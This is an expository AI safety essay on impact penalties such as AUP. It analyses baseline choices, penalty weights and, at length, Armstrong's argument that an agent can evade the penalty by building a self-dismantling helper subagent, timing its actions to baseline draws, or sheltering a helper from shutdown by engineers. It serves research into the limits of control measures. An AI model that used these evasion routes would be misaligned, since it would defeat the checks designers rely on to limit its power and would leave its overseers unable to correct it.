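Tong and colleagues kept the no-op and added a second term, which estimates how well the agent could do at its random auxiliary goals if it were in the other character's position. The term compares this estimate after an action with the one after the no-op, and rewards gains as well as penalising losses. An agent that has been stuck in a vat has learned that it can achieve little from there, so it places a high value on getting someone else out. With both terms, the agent rescued the trapped character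 between 99.5% and 99.8% of the time in all four layouts that had one.

The original penalty was still necessary. In the simplest layout without a trapped character, 99.2% of vats survived with both terms, but only 0.7% survived with the second term alone. In another empty layout, a third of the vats were broken even with both terms.

The rescues depended on the designers' value judgement that the agent should be rewarded for improving someone else's prospects. The designers also assumed that the other character's prospects are about the same as the agent's own would be in that position. If a child had climbed into an empty vat to hide from friends, the agent would probably smash the vat, because it would judge the child's prospects as if it were inside the vat itself.

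## When a randomly chosen baseline action is good enough

Picking a baseline action at random takes almost no work, whereas a safe default has to be designed again for each new environment. The argument for picking at random is that most of an agent's actions barely change what it can do afterwards. A cleaning robot that turns its head, takes a step or opens its gripper can still do nearly everything it could have done if it had paused. A random action is therefore probably close to the no-op, and by the triangle inequality, baselines that are close together give nearly the same penalties. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions are within 0.1 of the no-op, a random choice has a 99% chance of changing every unscaled penalty by at most 0.1.

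Whether most actions have little effect depends on which actions the designers make available. A random steering angle will take a fast car off the road. A program that types random characters into a computer will usually produce an error message, but one that picks random commands from a menu may delete somebody's files.

### Turner on arbitrary baselines

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked Turner why AUP compares actions with doing nothing rather than with, say, moving left. Turner said he had wondered about this himself. He described a world shaped like a branching tree, which has no real no-op because the agent always moves forward and every move closes off some options.

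A random baseline can still work in much of that tree. Suppose the agent makes ten choices between left and right, leading to 1,024 possible endings, and an auxiliary goal gives each ending an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Leaving discounting aside, the attainable utility after a move is the best reward remaining on that side. If n endings remain on each side, the two attainable utilities differ on average by

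2n / ((2n + 1)(n + 1))

At the first choice, n is 512 and the average difference is about 0.002, so it hardly matters which move is the baseline. At the last choice, n is 1 and the average difference is a third. Early choices matter more if similar endings cluster together. For example, if every ending on the left has a broken vase, the first move determines what happens to all the goals that need one.

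Turner said in the interview that a good no-op keeps the important options open, so that people can later correct the agent and give it the goal they should have given it at first. He expected impact penalties to struggle when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on that unknown goal. He also recalled concluding that this account of the no-op was incomplete.

For cases where the designers have no default in mind, Turner suggested using, at each step, the action that leaves the agent most able to pursue a wide range of random goals. He thought this would work in the gridworld with the crate, where an agent has nothing dangerous to acquire and keeps its options open by not jamming the crate in the corner. He ruled it out for the real world. In the five-action example, it would make seizing the resources the default. Filan suggested a default that only maintains the agent's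 current power, which Turner thought was probably better in general. He expected both to fail on a sushi conveyor belt, because each would favour stopping the sushi from falling off the end.

Turner had been less concerned about the choice in 2020, when he proposed a revised form of AUP that penalises only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. He wrote that designers of this version needn't be careful about which action they use as the no-op. He thought a randomly selected action would be fine, and that problems would arise only if the baseline action systematically made the agent better able to achieve its own goal. He gave no proof or experiment to support this.

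Turner's claim doesn't apply to ordinary AUP. He designed the revised penalty to stop an agent from gaining power, and a baseline action that breaks a vase wouldn't interfere with that. Designers who use ordinary AUP also want it to protect the vase, which it can't do if the baseline action breaks it.

### Drawing once or at every step

The risk from a random baseline also depends on how often the designers draw one and whether the agent sees which action they drew. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, one of which does serious harm and would earn the agent a lot of reward.

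If the designers draw one action and keep it, they have a 99% chance of a harmless baseline. In the other 1% of cases, the agent can do the harm at every step without a penalty. However, the designers can test a fixed baseline before they use it. With a very large λ, the agent just repeats the baseline action, so a few steps in a simulator would reveal an action that smashes things. The test could still miss an action that is harmless in the simulator but harmful elsewhere, such as stepping left, which is dangerous at the top of a staircase.

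Drawing a new baseline at every step might seem safer, because no single bad draw lasts. But if the agent sees each draw before it acts, it can wait for the one it wants. With a 1% chance per step, the harmful action comes up at least once within 100 steps with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A patient agent loses little by waiting until the harmful action is drawn as the baseline. If that action is worth 1 whenever the agent takes it, waiting for the first such draw is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99γ) at the start. This is 0.72 with γ = 0.996, the default of Turner and colleagues, but only 0.09 with γ = 0.9. While it waits, the agent can avoid all penalties by copying whichever harmless action is drawn.

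A larger λ doesn't solve this, because it makes the agent copy every randomly drawn action. The agent would then have the same 63% chance of taking the harmful action within 100 steps, even if it had nothing to gain. In the five-action example, it would smash something or seize the resources on two steps out of five.

The designers can prevent this by drawing the baseline only after the agent has committed to an action. The agent then can't time its actions to suit the draw, so it can only plan for the average penalty over all the actions that might be drawn. It may work out earlier draws from the penalties it received, but it can't use them to predict the next one.

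The average penalty is weaker than the penalty from a harmless baseline. Suppose all the harmless actions leave the same utilities attainable, the harmful action is D units away from them, and p is the probability of drawing it. The average penalty is (1 − p)D for the harmful action and pD for any harmless one. The agent's choice depends on the gap between them:

(1 − 2p) · D

With p at 1%, the gap is 98% of what it would be with a harmless baseline, and the designers can make up the difference by raising λ about 2%. With p at 40%, the gap is only 20% of what it would be. If more than half of the draws are harmful in the same way, the penalty favours doing harm.

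Keeping the randomly chosen baseline secret doesn't help against an agent that can make its own actions irrelevant. In a scenario that Armstrong put to Turner, the agent builds a second AI to pursue its goal and then takes the baseline action forever, which incurs no penalty. An agent that doesn't know the baseline can't do this, but the second AI could restrain it so that all its actions leave the same utilities attainable. The penalty is then zero whichever baseline the designers draw.

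### Combining the draws in the five-action example

Designers who can calculate the attainable utilities after every action don't need to pick a baseline at random, because they can combine all the baselines into one penalty. In the five-action example, they could average each action's five penalties or, more cautiously, take the largest. They could also find the mean or median attainable utility for each goal and measure the distance from that. For each method, the next table gives the penalty before multiplying, the agent's choice at a multiplier of 0.5, and the range of multipliers at which the agent steps left.

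| Method | wait | left | right | smash | seize | Choice at 0.5 | Steps left between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five penalties | 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 14.6 | smash | 0.56 and 6 |
| Largest of the five penalties | 16 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 23 | seize | 0.63 and 1.2 |
| Distance from average utilities | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | left | 0.31 and 1.2 |
| Distance from median utilities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 | left | 0.3 and 1.2 |

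With the average of the five penalties, smashing scores 3 − 4.2 = −1.2 and stepping left scores 1.2 − 2.6 = −1.4, so the agent smashes, even though three of the five baselines would each have made it step left. The agent steps left under the average only if the multiplier is above about 0.56.

Averaging the utilities first gives a better result than averaging the penalties because it penalizes moderate actions less. Smashing and seizing are at the extremes on both goals, so their penalties are the same under either method. Waiting is far below seizing and well above smashing, and averaging the penalties counts both gaps against it. When the designers average the utilities first, they get 10.2 for goal 1 and 11.2 for goal 2. The gaps then partly cancel, and the penalty for waiting falls from 5 to 1.4.

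Taking the largest penalty is the least cautious method here. Smashing and seizing are 23 units apart, so each has a largest penalty of 23. Stepping left is harmless, but it is 17 units from seizing, so its largest penalty is 17. The harmful actions are therefore penalized only 6 units more than the harmless one, which at a multiplier of 0.5 isn't enough to outweigh the extra reward for seizing.

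The average of the five penalties does better if the designers start with a large multiplier and lower it. The agent waits until the multiplier falls below 6, then steps left until it falls to about 0.56, almost eleven times lower. With waiting as the baseline, the corresponding range is 1.2 to 0.3, a factor of only four. Designers who use the average penalty are therefore less likely to skip the safe range by lowering the multiplier too fast. The average penalty is a poor choice mainly for designers who set the multiplier in advance, assuming their random baseline will behave like a no-op.

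The scale term complicates averaging. If the designers divide each penalty by the scale term for its own baseline before averaging, weak baselines, such as smashing, count for more, and the agent steps left only if λ is above about 17. If they instead divide the average penalty by 20, the scale term for waiting, the agent steps left if λ is above about 11. Dividing by each baseline's own scale term also leaves the average undefined if one of the possible baselines switches the agent off, because that baseline's scale term is zero.

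### Why the median resists bad actions

In order, the five utilities for goal 1 are 4, 9, 10, 10 and 18, so the median, or middle value, is 10. For goal 2 they are 9, 9, 10, 10 and 18, and the median is again 10. These medians equal the utilities that remain attainable after waiting, even though we didn't use the fact that waiting is the idle action to calculate them.

The method also works here if the agent can't wait. With only left, right, smash and seize on the list, the median for each goal is 9.5, halfway between the two middle values. Stepping left is 1 unit from this reference point, smashing is 6 and seizing is 17. At a multiplier of 0.5, the agent still steps left, which scores 0.7, while smashing scores 0.

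A minority of harmful actions can't move the median very far. If more than half of the actions are harmless, the median for each goal lies between the lowest and highest values that harmless actions leave, however extreme the others are. If seizing left 1,800 attainable for each goal instead of 18, the medians would still be 10, but the averages would rise to about 367. With the averages as the reference, the agent's penalty would shrink as it gained power, up to that level.

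The median works even when every action is harmful, provided that the harms differ. Suppose a robot is in a crowded china shop where each possible movement breaks a different plate. Only one movement affects a goal that depends on one particular plate, so the median value for that goal is its value with the plate intact. Taking the median separately for each goal therefore gives a reference point with no broken plates, though no single action can achieve it. The robot is penalized for whichever plate it breaks, so, as with the average reference, it has a reason to finish quickly.

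A median baseline fails when most actions do the same kind of harm. If a car on a bend has twenty possible steering angles and only three keep it on the road, the median attainable utility is that of a wreck. Crashing then counts as zero impact, as does any other action that leaves the car unable to attain anything. The median baseline is a crash every time, whereas a randomly chosen action would keep the car on the road 15% of the time.

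Duplicate actions, such as several tools for smashing the same obstacle, can create such a majority. With three tools in the five-action example, the medians fall to 9 and 9, and the agent still steps left by a margin of 0.2. With four tools, the median for goal 1 is 6.5. Stepping left is then 3.5 units from the reference and smashing is only 2.5, so the agent smashes the obstacle. The designers could merge actions that leave nearly the same utilities attainable, but they would have to decide how similar two actions must be to merge them.

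A language model or a robot with many joints has too many actions for designers to evaluate them all, so they would have to estimate the median from a random sample. If 1% of actions do the same kind of harm, a random sample of three has a harmful majority only 0.03% of the time. Even if the designers drew a new sample at every step and the agent could see it, the chance of at least one harmful majority in 100 steps would be about 3%. If they drew only one action per step, the chance of drawing a harmful one at least once would be 63%. If 40% of actions do the same kind of harm, the chance of a harmful majority is 21% in a sample of fifteen and about 2% in a sample of 101. Larger samples help only if fewer than half of all actions are harmful, and each extra action requires another Q-value for every auxiliary goal.

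### Using many actions to set the unit of impact

Turner used many similar actions for a different purpose in his first version of AUP, from 2018. The no-op was still the baseline, but he needed a unit of impact. He imagined a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending that signal would be one unit, and the designers would allow the agent a fixed number of units.

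If making the paperclip had a large effect, the unit would be too big and the agent could do a lot of damage within its allowance. Turner therefore suggested measuring 50 similar actions and taking the smallest penalty above zero. The agent would repeat this at every step and keep the smallest value it had found. He wanted the unit to be at most the impact of one paperclip, so an underestimate was acceptable.

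Using the smallest value is safe here because a unit that is too small only makes the agent more cautious. One ordinary action among the 50 is enough to keep the unit small. Even if each action independently had a 40% chance of being unsuitable, the chance that all 50 were unsuitable would be about 1 in 10²⁰. In practice, though, similar actions could share a fault, such as a power supply that fails whenever any of the devices runs.

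The agent can become too cautious. If one measurement is 100 times smaller than the rest, every later penalty is 100 times larger, and the unit never rises again. Turner also had to stop the agent from increasing the unit to allow itself more impact. The agent's utility couldn't exceed 1, so he gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expected to increase the unit. If the unit were zero, every action except the no-op would get the same penalty and the agent would do nothing.

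Setting the baseline too low or too high can be unsafe. A baseline that uses the lowest attainable utilities favours smashing things, while one that uses the highest favours seizing power. The median avoids both extremes, but it works only if most of the actions are harmless, whereas Turner's unit of impact needs only one suitable action.

### Adjusting the penalty weight afterwards

Adjusting λ while the agent runs, as Overman and Bayati do, won't correct a bad random baseline. Their method needs a safe baseline, and they suggest three ways to choose one: a designated "do nothing" option, the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm, or the action whose scores vary least across overseers (anything that scores the agent's actions, such as a smaller AI model). If the overseers' scores were the attainable utilities in the five-action example, the third rule couldn't distinguish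 waiting from seizing, because the two goals are equally attainable after either action, so the scores don't vary in either case.

After every action, they update the penalty weight by

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss measures the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. When the baseline is harmless, a larger λ pushes the agent towards safety. When the baseline is smashing, a larger λ pushes it towards smashing. Suppose the designers tolerate an average loss of 0.05 and each smash has a loss of 1. Every smash then raises λ by 0.95η, which makes the agent even less likely to do anything else.

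## When the baseline favours the agent's own goal

If the baseline action advances the agent's own goal, raising λ pushes the agent harder towards that goal. Designers add an impact penalty because they suspect the goal leaves something out, so a baseline that favours the goal defeats the penalty's purpose.

### The extreme case

Suppose the baseline action in every state is the one an agent with no penalty would take, and call that agent's policy π\*. For any policy π, let V(π) be its expected total discounted reward and C(π) its expected total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. The penalised agent then maximises V(π) − λC(π).

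C(π) is never negative, because every penalty is zero or more. C(π\*) is exactly zero, because an agent that follows π\* takes the baseline action at every step. So for any policy π and any λ

V(π) − λC(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ V(π\*) = V(π\*) − λC(π\*)

The leftmost term is the penalised agent's score for some other policy. Removing the penalty can't lower that score, which gives the first inequality. No policy earns more reward than π\*, which gives the second. π\* incurs no penalty, so its score is the same with or without one. The penalised agent therefore can't do better than π\*, however large λ is.

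This result extends the five-action example, in which the agent seized the resources when seizing was the baseline, to any number of steps. It holds for any choice of auxiliary goals, with or without rollouts, because the two simulated branches are identical when the agent takes b. A large λ even removes some harmless alternatives. If a safer policy earns exactly as much reward as π\*, an unpenalised agent might follow either, but a penalised agent has a reason to avoid the safer policy wherever it departs from b.

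A similar argument applies to baselines that pursue the goal imperfectly. Let β be the policy of always taking the baseline action. The agent can copy β without any penalty, so the policy it chooses must score at least V(β) after penalties, and therefore earn at least V(β) in reward. If β achieves 90% of the best possible total, the agent will achieve at least 90% for any λ. When b is the no-op, this minimum is the reward the agent would get by staying idle, which is usually very little.

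### Small advantages add up

A slight bias is enough if it repeats. Let the agent's power be how well it could achieve its own goal if it tried, and suppose the baseline action raises this by 0.1% at each step. After 1,000 steps, an agent that copies the baseline has

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

times its initial power and has paid nothing, because each step's comparison starts from the power it already has. If the baseline were a no-op that left power unchanged, and the auxiliary goals became easier at the same rate, each step would cost 0.001λ and the whole climb would cost about λ.

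Now suppose each baseline action is equally likely to raise or lower power by 0.1%. When every step goes in the same direction, the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps, but when the direction is random, the typical net change grows roughly with the square root of that number. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so after 1,000 steps the typical net change is about 3%, up or down. This is why Turner could accept a random baseline action but not one that systematically helps the agent.

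It also means a short test can miss a bias. If 51% of the draws raise power and 49% lower it, the expected gain over 100 steps is 0.2%, while luck alone typically moves the result by about 1%. After 100,000 steps, the agent's power has typically grown sevenfold.

Comparing against the starting state would detect this growth, but would also bring back interference. If the penalty instead used a reference agent that had followed the baseline policy since the start, it would miss the growth, because the reference agent would have become just as powerful.

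An agent that sees each random draw before it acts can also create a bias where there was none. Suppose its job takes 500 of the 1,000 steps and leaves its power unchanged. Working is 0.1% away from either kind of draw, so the penalty for a step of work is about the same whenever the agent does it. The agent can then work when the draw would lower its power and copy the draw when that would raise its power. Its power ends up 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.65, times as large, with no more penalty than the job required. Its power rises on half as many steps as it would under the steady drift. Drawing the baseline after the agent has committed to an action prevents this too.

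### A baseline that works against the goal

If the baseline action lowers power by 0.1% a step, an agent that copies it for 1,000 steps keeps 37% of its original power. The penalty then discourages ordinary maintenance, because an agent that keeps its power constant incurs a total penalty of about λ, as much as it would for becoming 2.7 times as powerful under a neutral baseline.

A baseline that hinders the goal can be dangerous as well as wasteful, depending on how it hinders it. A delivery robot whose baseline action is to put its parcel down loses time. If the baseline action is to throw the parcel over a railing, the robot may injure somebody, and a large λ makes it throw every parcel. Lowering λ may not help, because an agent that has wrecked something useful can be closer to a weakened baseline than an agent that works carefully. This happened when the baseline action was for the agent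 to switch itself off.

Designers are more likely to notice a baseline that hinders the agent's goal than one that favours it. When they start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, a hindering baseline makes the agent idle or clumsy. If the baseline favours the goal, the agent does its job well from the start, so the designers have no reason to suspect that the penalty isn't working.

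### How such a baseline arises without anyone choosing it

Designers who want a realistic default may train one, as Turner suggested with his "dumber" policy. If they train it on the task reward, which is the obvious choice, the default pursues the same goal as the agent, and the agent will pursue that goal at least as far as the default does. The default that keeps many random goals achievable, which Turner ruled out for the real world, would also favour the agent's own goal.

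Retraining can make a small bias grow. Suppose the penalty lets each version of an agent become 10% more powerful than its baseline, and the designers use each version as the baseline for the next. After ten versions, the agent can be 2.6 times as powerful as the original baseline. The designers could avoid this by keeping the original baseline, or by training the baseline on a different reward.

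Even an ordinary no-op can favour the agent's goal if some process already serves that goal when left alone. For example, an agent might be rewarded for a shop's sales in a company whose advertising software raises its own budget whenever sales rise. If the agent does nothing, the budget keeps growing. The agent didn't start this process and shouldn't be penalised for it, for the same reason that it shouldn't be penalised when somebody eats the sushi. But the penalty also discourages the agent from capping the budget, because a cap would depart from a baseline in which the budget keeps growing and serving the agent's goal.

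*Towards a New Impact Measure*, which presents Turner's first version of AUP, proves a theorem called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the agent could pursue its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could pursue at least one other goal. That version used every computable goal as an auxiliary goal, so the penalty always counted the change. Turner concluded that no plan can maximise the agent's goal and leave every other attainable utility unchanged, except when doing nothing already maximises the goal, which is the case discussed here.

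When doing nothing is the best plan, the agent can follow it without a penalty. In that version, the agent's earlier impacts count only against plans that involve further action. The agent therefore has a reason to set things up so that doing nothing serves its goal. The stepwise baseline then includes whatever the agent has set up, as it does any other effect already in motion.

### Armstrong's subagent argument

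Armstrong arranges this by having the agent build a helper, or subagent, that pursues the goal on its behalf. Once the helper is running, the agent chooses the no-op forever, so its stepwise penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. If the helper can do everything the agent could, the no-op is as good as any action an unpenalised agent could take, and the proof above applies from that point on.

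*Appendix*, a post Armstrong subtitled "how a subagent could get powerful", gives an example. A robot stands in a long corridor and gets a reward of 1 when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. To keep the robot away from them, the designers add one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Stepping closer to an alcove makes this goal easier to achieve, so it incurs a penalty. With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove.

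The robot could instead build a helper from parts lying beside it. While building, the robot stays two moves from the alcove, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change. The helper then walks to the alcove, learns to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. Suppose walking to the blue button takes the robot 40 turns, building the helper takes 10, and the helper needs three more to get there. With γ = 0.95, the blue button is worth 0.13 to a robot that walks and 0.51 to one that builds. If the robot has to be on the button itself, the helper can carry it there.

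Switching on the helper incurs no penalty, even though an assistant that can teleport ought to make the red button easier to reach. Armstrong achieves this through the definition of attainable utility, which assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can after its current action. The agent programs the helper to take itself apart if the agent starts pursuing any auxiliary goal on the next turn. Under the assumption, the helper is then gone, so every auxiliary goal is exactly as attainable as if the agent had paused. The agent never actually pursues an auxiliary goal, so the helper stays intact and goes to work.

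An unfinished helper that the agent could still reprogram would count as an increase in the agent's abilities, so the agent fixes the program early, makes it hard to change, and adds the legs last. The agent must also give up some control over the helper. If the helper would obey a shouted order to go to the red button, the agent's own attainable utility would rise as the helper approached the button.

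Some AI systems already start helpers routinely. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes a coding agent that passes a search of a program's files to a subagent and pauses until the results come back. An AUP penalty with a one-step comparison would count every pause as zero impact, although this isn't an example of evasion because the subagent reports back.

### What the inaction baseline still prevents

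The inaction baseline weakens Armstrong's argument, because the helper's effects remain visible after the agent stops. His summary of the problem, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows that with this baseline the result depends on what the penalty measures.

In its main example, the agent starts eight steps from a red button, and pressing that button is the only auxiliary goal. A penalty on gains makes the agent stay at least eight steps away, so it needs 28 turns to reach the blue button that earns its reward. If the agent builds a helper, the helper can go directly to the blue button in nine turns. Even when the helper is right beside the red button, the agent itself would need eight turns to get there, so the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.95 and five turns to build the helper, the agent's discounted reward is 0.49 if it uses the helper and 0.24 if it walks.

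The designers could try to count the helper's abilities too, but they would need to define a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button, and there is no obvious way to measure a boulder's ability to press the button.

This baseline still constrains the helper somewhat. If the helper headed for the red button, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the agent's attainable utility would rise. The rule against being able to press the button has therefore become a weaker rule against pressing it. The following table gives his results.

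| What the penalty measures | With stepwise inaction | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | helper removes the penalty | penalty still works |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | helper removes the penalty | penalty still works |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | helper removes the penalty | helper removes most of the penalty |

Penalties on losses still work because an agent can't use an independent helper to hide its own weakness. If the agent has to give its legs to the helper, for instance, it can no longer reach the red button. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP, which was supposed to limit power, more than they undermine relative reachability, which was supposed to keep options open. In his most extreme case, the agent seals itself inside a helper that has promised to obey it only in circumstances that will never arise. The helper is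 then the same agent with fewer restrictions.

Armstrong worked these cases out by hand on drawn grids, and he admits that a helper has to satisfy more conditions as the number of auxiliary goals grows. It is a conjecture that a powerful agent could satisfy them all in a realistic world. But the helper only has to make the penalty lower than it would be for any other useful plan, not reduce it to zero.

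### Whether rollouts catch the helper

A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that the problem is delayed effects, whether or not a helper is involved. A rollout would simulate the helper acting while the agent idles, and the agent would be penalised for building the helper if the helper achieved any auxiliary goal on its own. The designers could ensure this by adding a goal that rewards reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. The helper would inevitably change something, so the rollouts with and without it would differ.

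Including that goal would penalise the helper, but it would also penalise nearly everything else. Even an agent that takes one step to the left and then idles has left the original state. Armstrong made the related objection that the penalty for the helper must be larger than the penalty for doing the job safely. The agent is penalised for the helper only once, and an intelligent helper can control its effects on the auxiliary goals very finely.

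Sometimes a rollout even gives the agent an extra reason to build a helper. On the winding road, a driver that incurs a penalty of 0.5 at each of twenty bends has a total penalty of 10. If it builds a helper to steer and then idles, it incurs a penalty of about 0.5 only once.

Rollouts do restrict the helper. As soon as the helper exists, the stepwise baseline behaves like an inaction baseline, so in the corridor with the alcoves, the helper can learn to teleport but can't stand on the red button.

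This protection depends on using the same policy throughout. If the rollouts continue with a policy π₀ that differs from the baseline action, as *(In)action rollouts* allows, Armstrong's agent can tell its helper to preserve the auxiliary goals as long as the agent follows π₀, and to act without restriction otherwise. The simulated agent follows π₀, so the penalty for building the helper is zero. The real agent repeats the baseline action, so the helper soon sees it depart from π₀ and is no longer restricted. Designers who replace the no-op with a random action b therefore need to continue both branches with b as well.

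### Changing what the penalty measures

Commenting on Armstrong's teleporter example, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main open challenge for impact penalties. In 2020 he tried to close that gap with a revised penalty that uses the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal.

A helper that takes itself apart whenever the agent pursues an auxiliary goal is no use here, because the agent wants the helper for that very goal. Let W(a) be how well the agent could pursue its own goal from the state that follows action a. The revised penalty is

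λ · max( W(a) − W(∅), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

where V(s) is the best the agent can do at its own goal from s, and the denominator is how much it loses by pausing for one step. Reward collected during the step isn't counted in W, so the agent can earn reward without a penalty as long as it doesn't become more able to earn it later. If pausing is already the best action, the denominator is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent should then pause. An agent with a working helper would be happy to comply.

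Building the helper would still incur a penalty, but Armstrong found a way around it, based on a problem that a commenter called Ofer had noticed first. Suppose the agent can finish the helper on turn 10. It programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn and then start work if finished on turn 10, but to start immediately if finished on turn 11. The helper starts work on turn 11 in both cases, so at every turn, carrying on and pausing leave the goal equally attainable, and the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.996, the delay reduces the helper's value to the agent by 0.4%. By the same reasoning, a rollout of 100 idle steps would force a delay of about 100 turns, which loses a third of the value, and the helper would then work without restriction.

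Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is that the agent can restrict its own future actions. He noted that earlier objections to AUP had come from design choices that could be fixed, and said he would be surprised if this one couldn't be resolved. But he accepted that the problem had remained through all his revisions, and that this was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

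Other researchers doubted the revised penalty for reasons unrelated to helpers. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips without increasing production capacity. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the manager could then repair a broken machine or switch to better steel, and said he didn't know what it meant to optimise for something without becoming more able to achieve it. Vika imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would apply when the AI read biology textbooks, but not when it let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, since a pandemic wouldn't make it better at designing viruses. Turner had tested the idea only in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for ordinary model-free AUP. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was inclined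 to think there was no clean way to penalise power within this framework.

### Changing or removing the baseline

A commenter on Armstrong's summary suggested deleting the baseline term from AUP, so that the agent would be penalised for its total attainable utility after each action. The helper would then gain nothing by matching the baseline. The commenter recognised that such an agent might try to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. Turner replied that the change would stop people from actually pursuing those goals if the agent could observe the whole world, but he thought the idea looked decent otherwise.

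Deleting the term is also bad because the penalty becomes the distance from a state where nothing is attainable. In the five-action example, the agent then never steps left, just as when its baseline action was to switch itself off.

Another suggestion was to compare each new state with the one just before it, as if no time passed during the no-op. Armstrong answered that this would disturb the comparison for goals whose value changes with time, and that it wouldn't stop the agent from building a helper.

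On AXRP, Turner described a different kind of default, an inaction policy he had considered in 2018. The agent presses a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan, then waits for a month or two. If the engineers dislike the plan, they shut the agent down. If this policy is used only in the simulated branches, it has the weakness that Armstrong identified, because the helper can tell that nobody has pressed the real button. If pressing the button is also the baseline action, an agent that copies the baseline to avoid penalties has to call in the engineers. The helper is then safe from shutdown only if the engineers fail to recognise it or can't switch it off.
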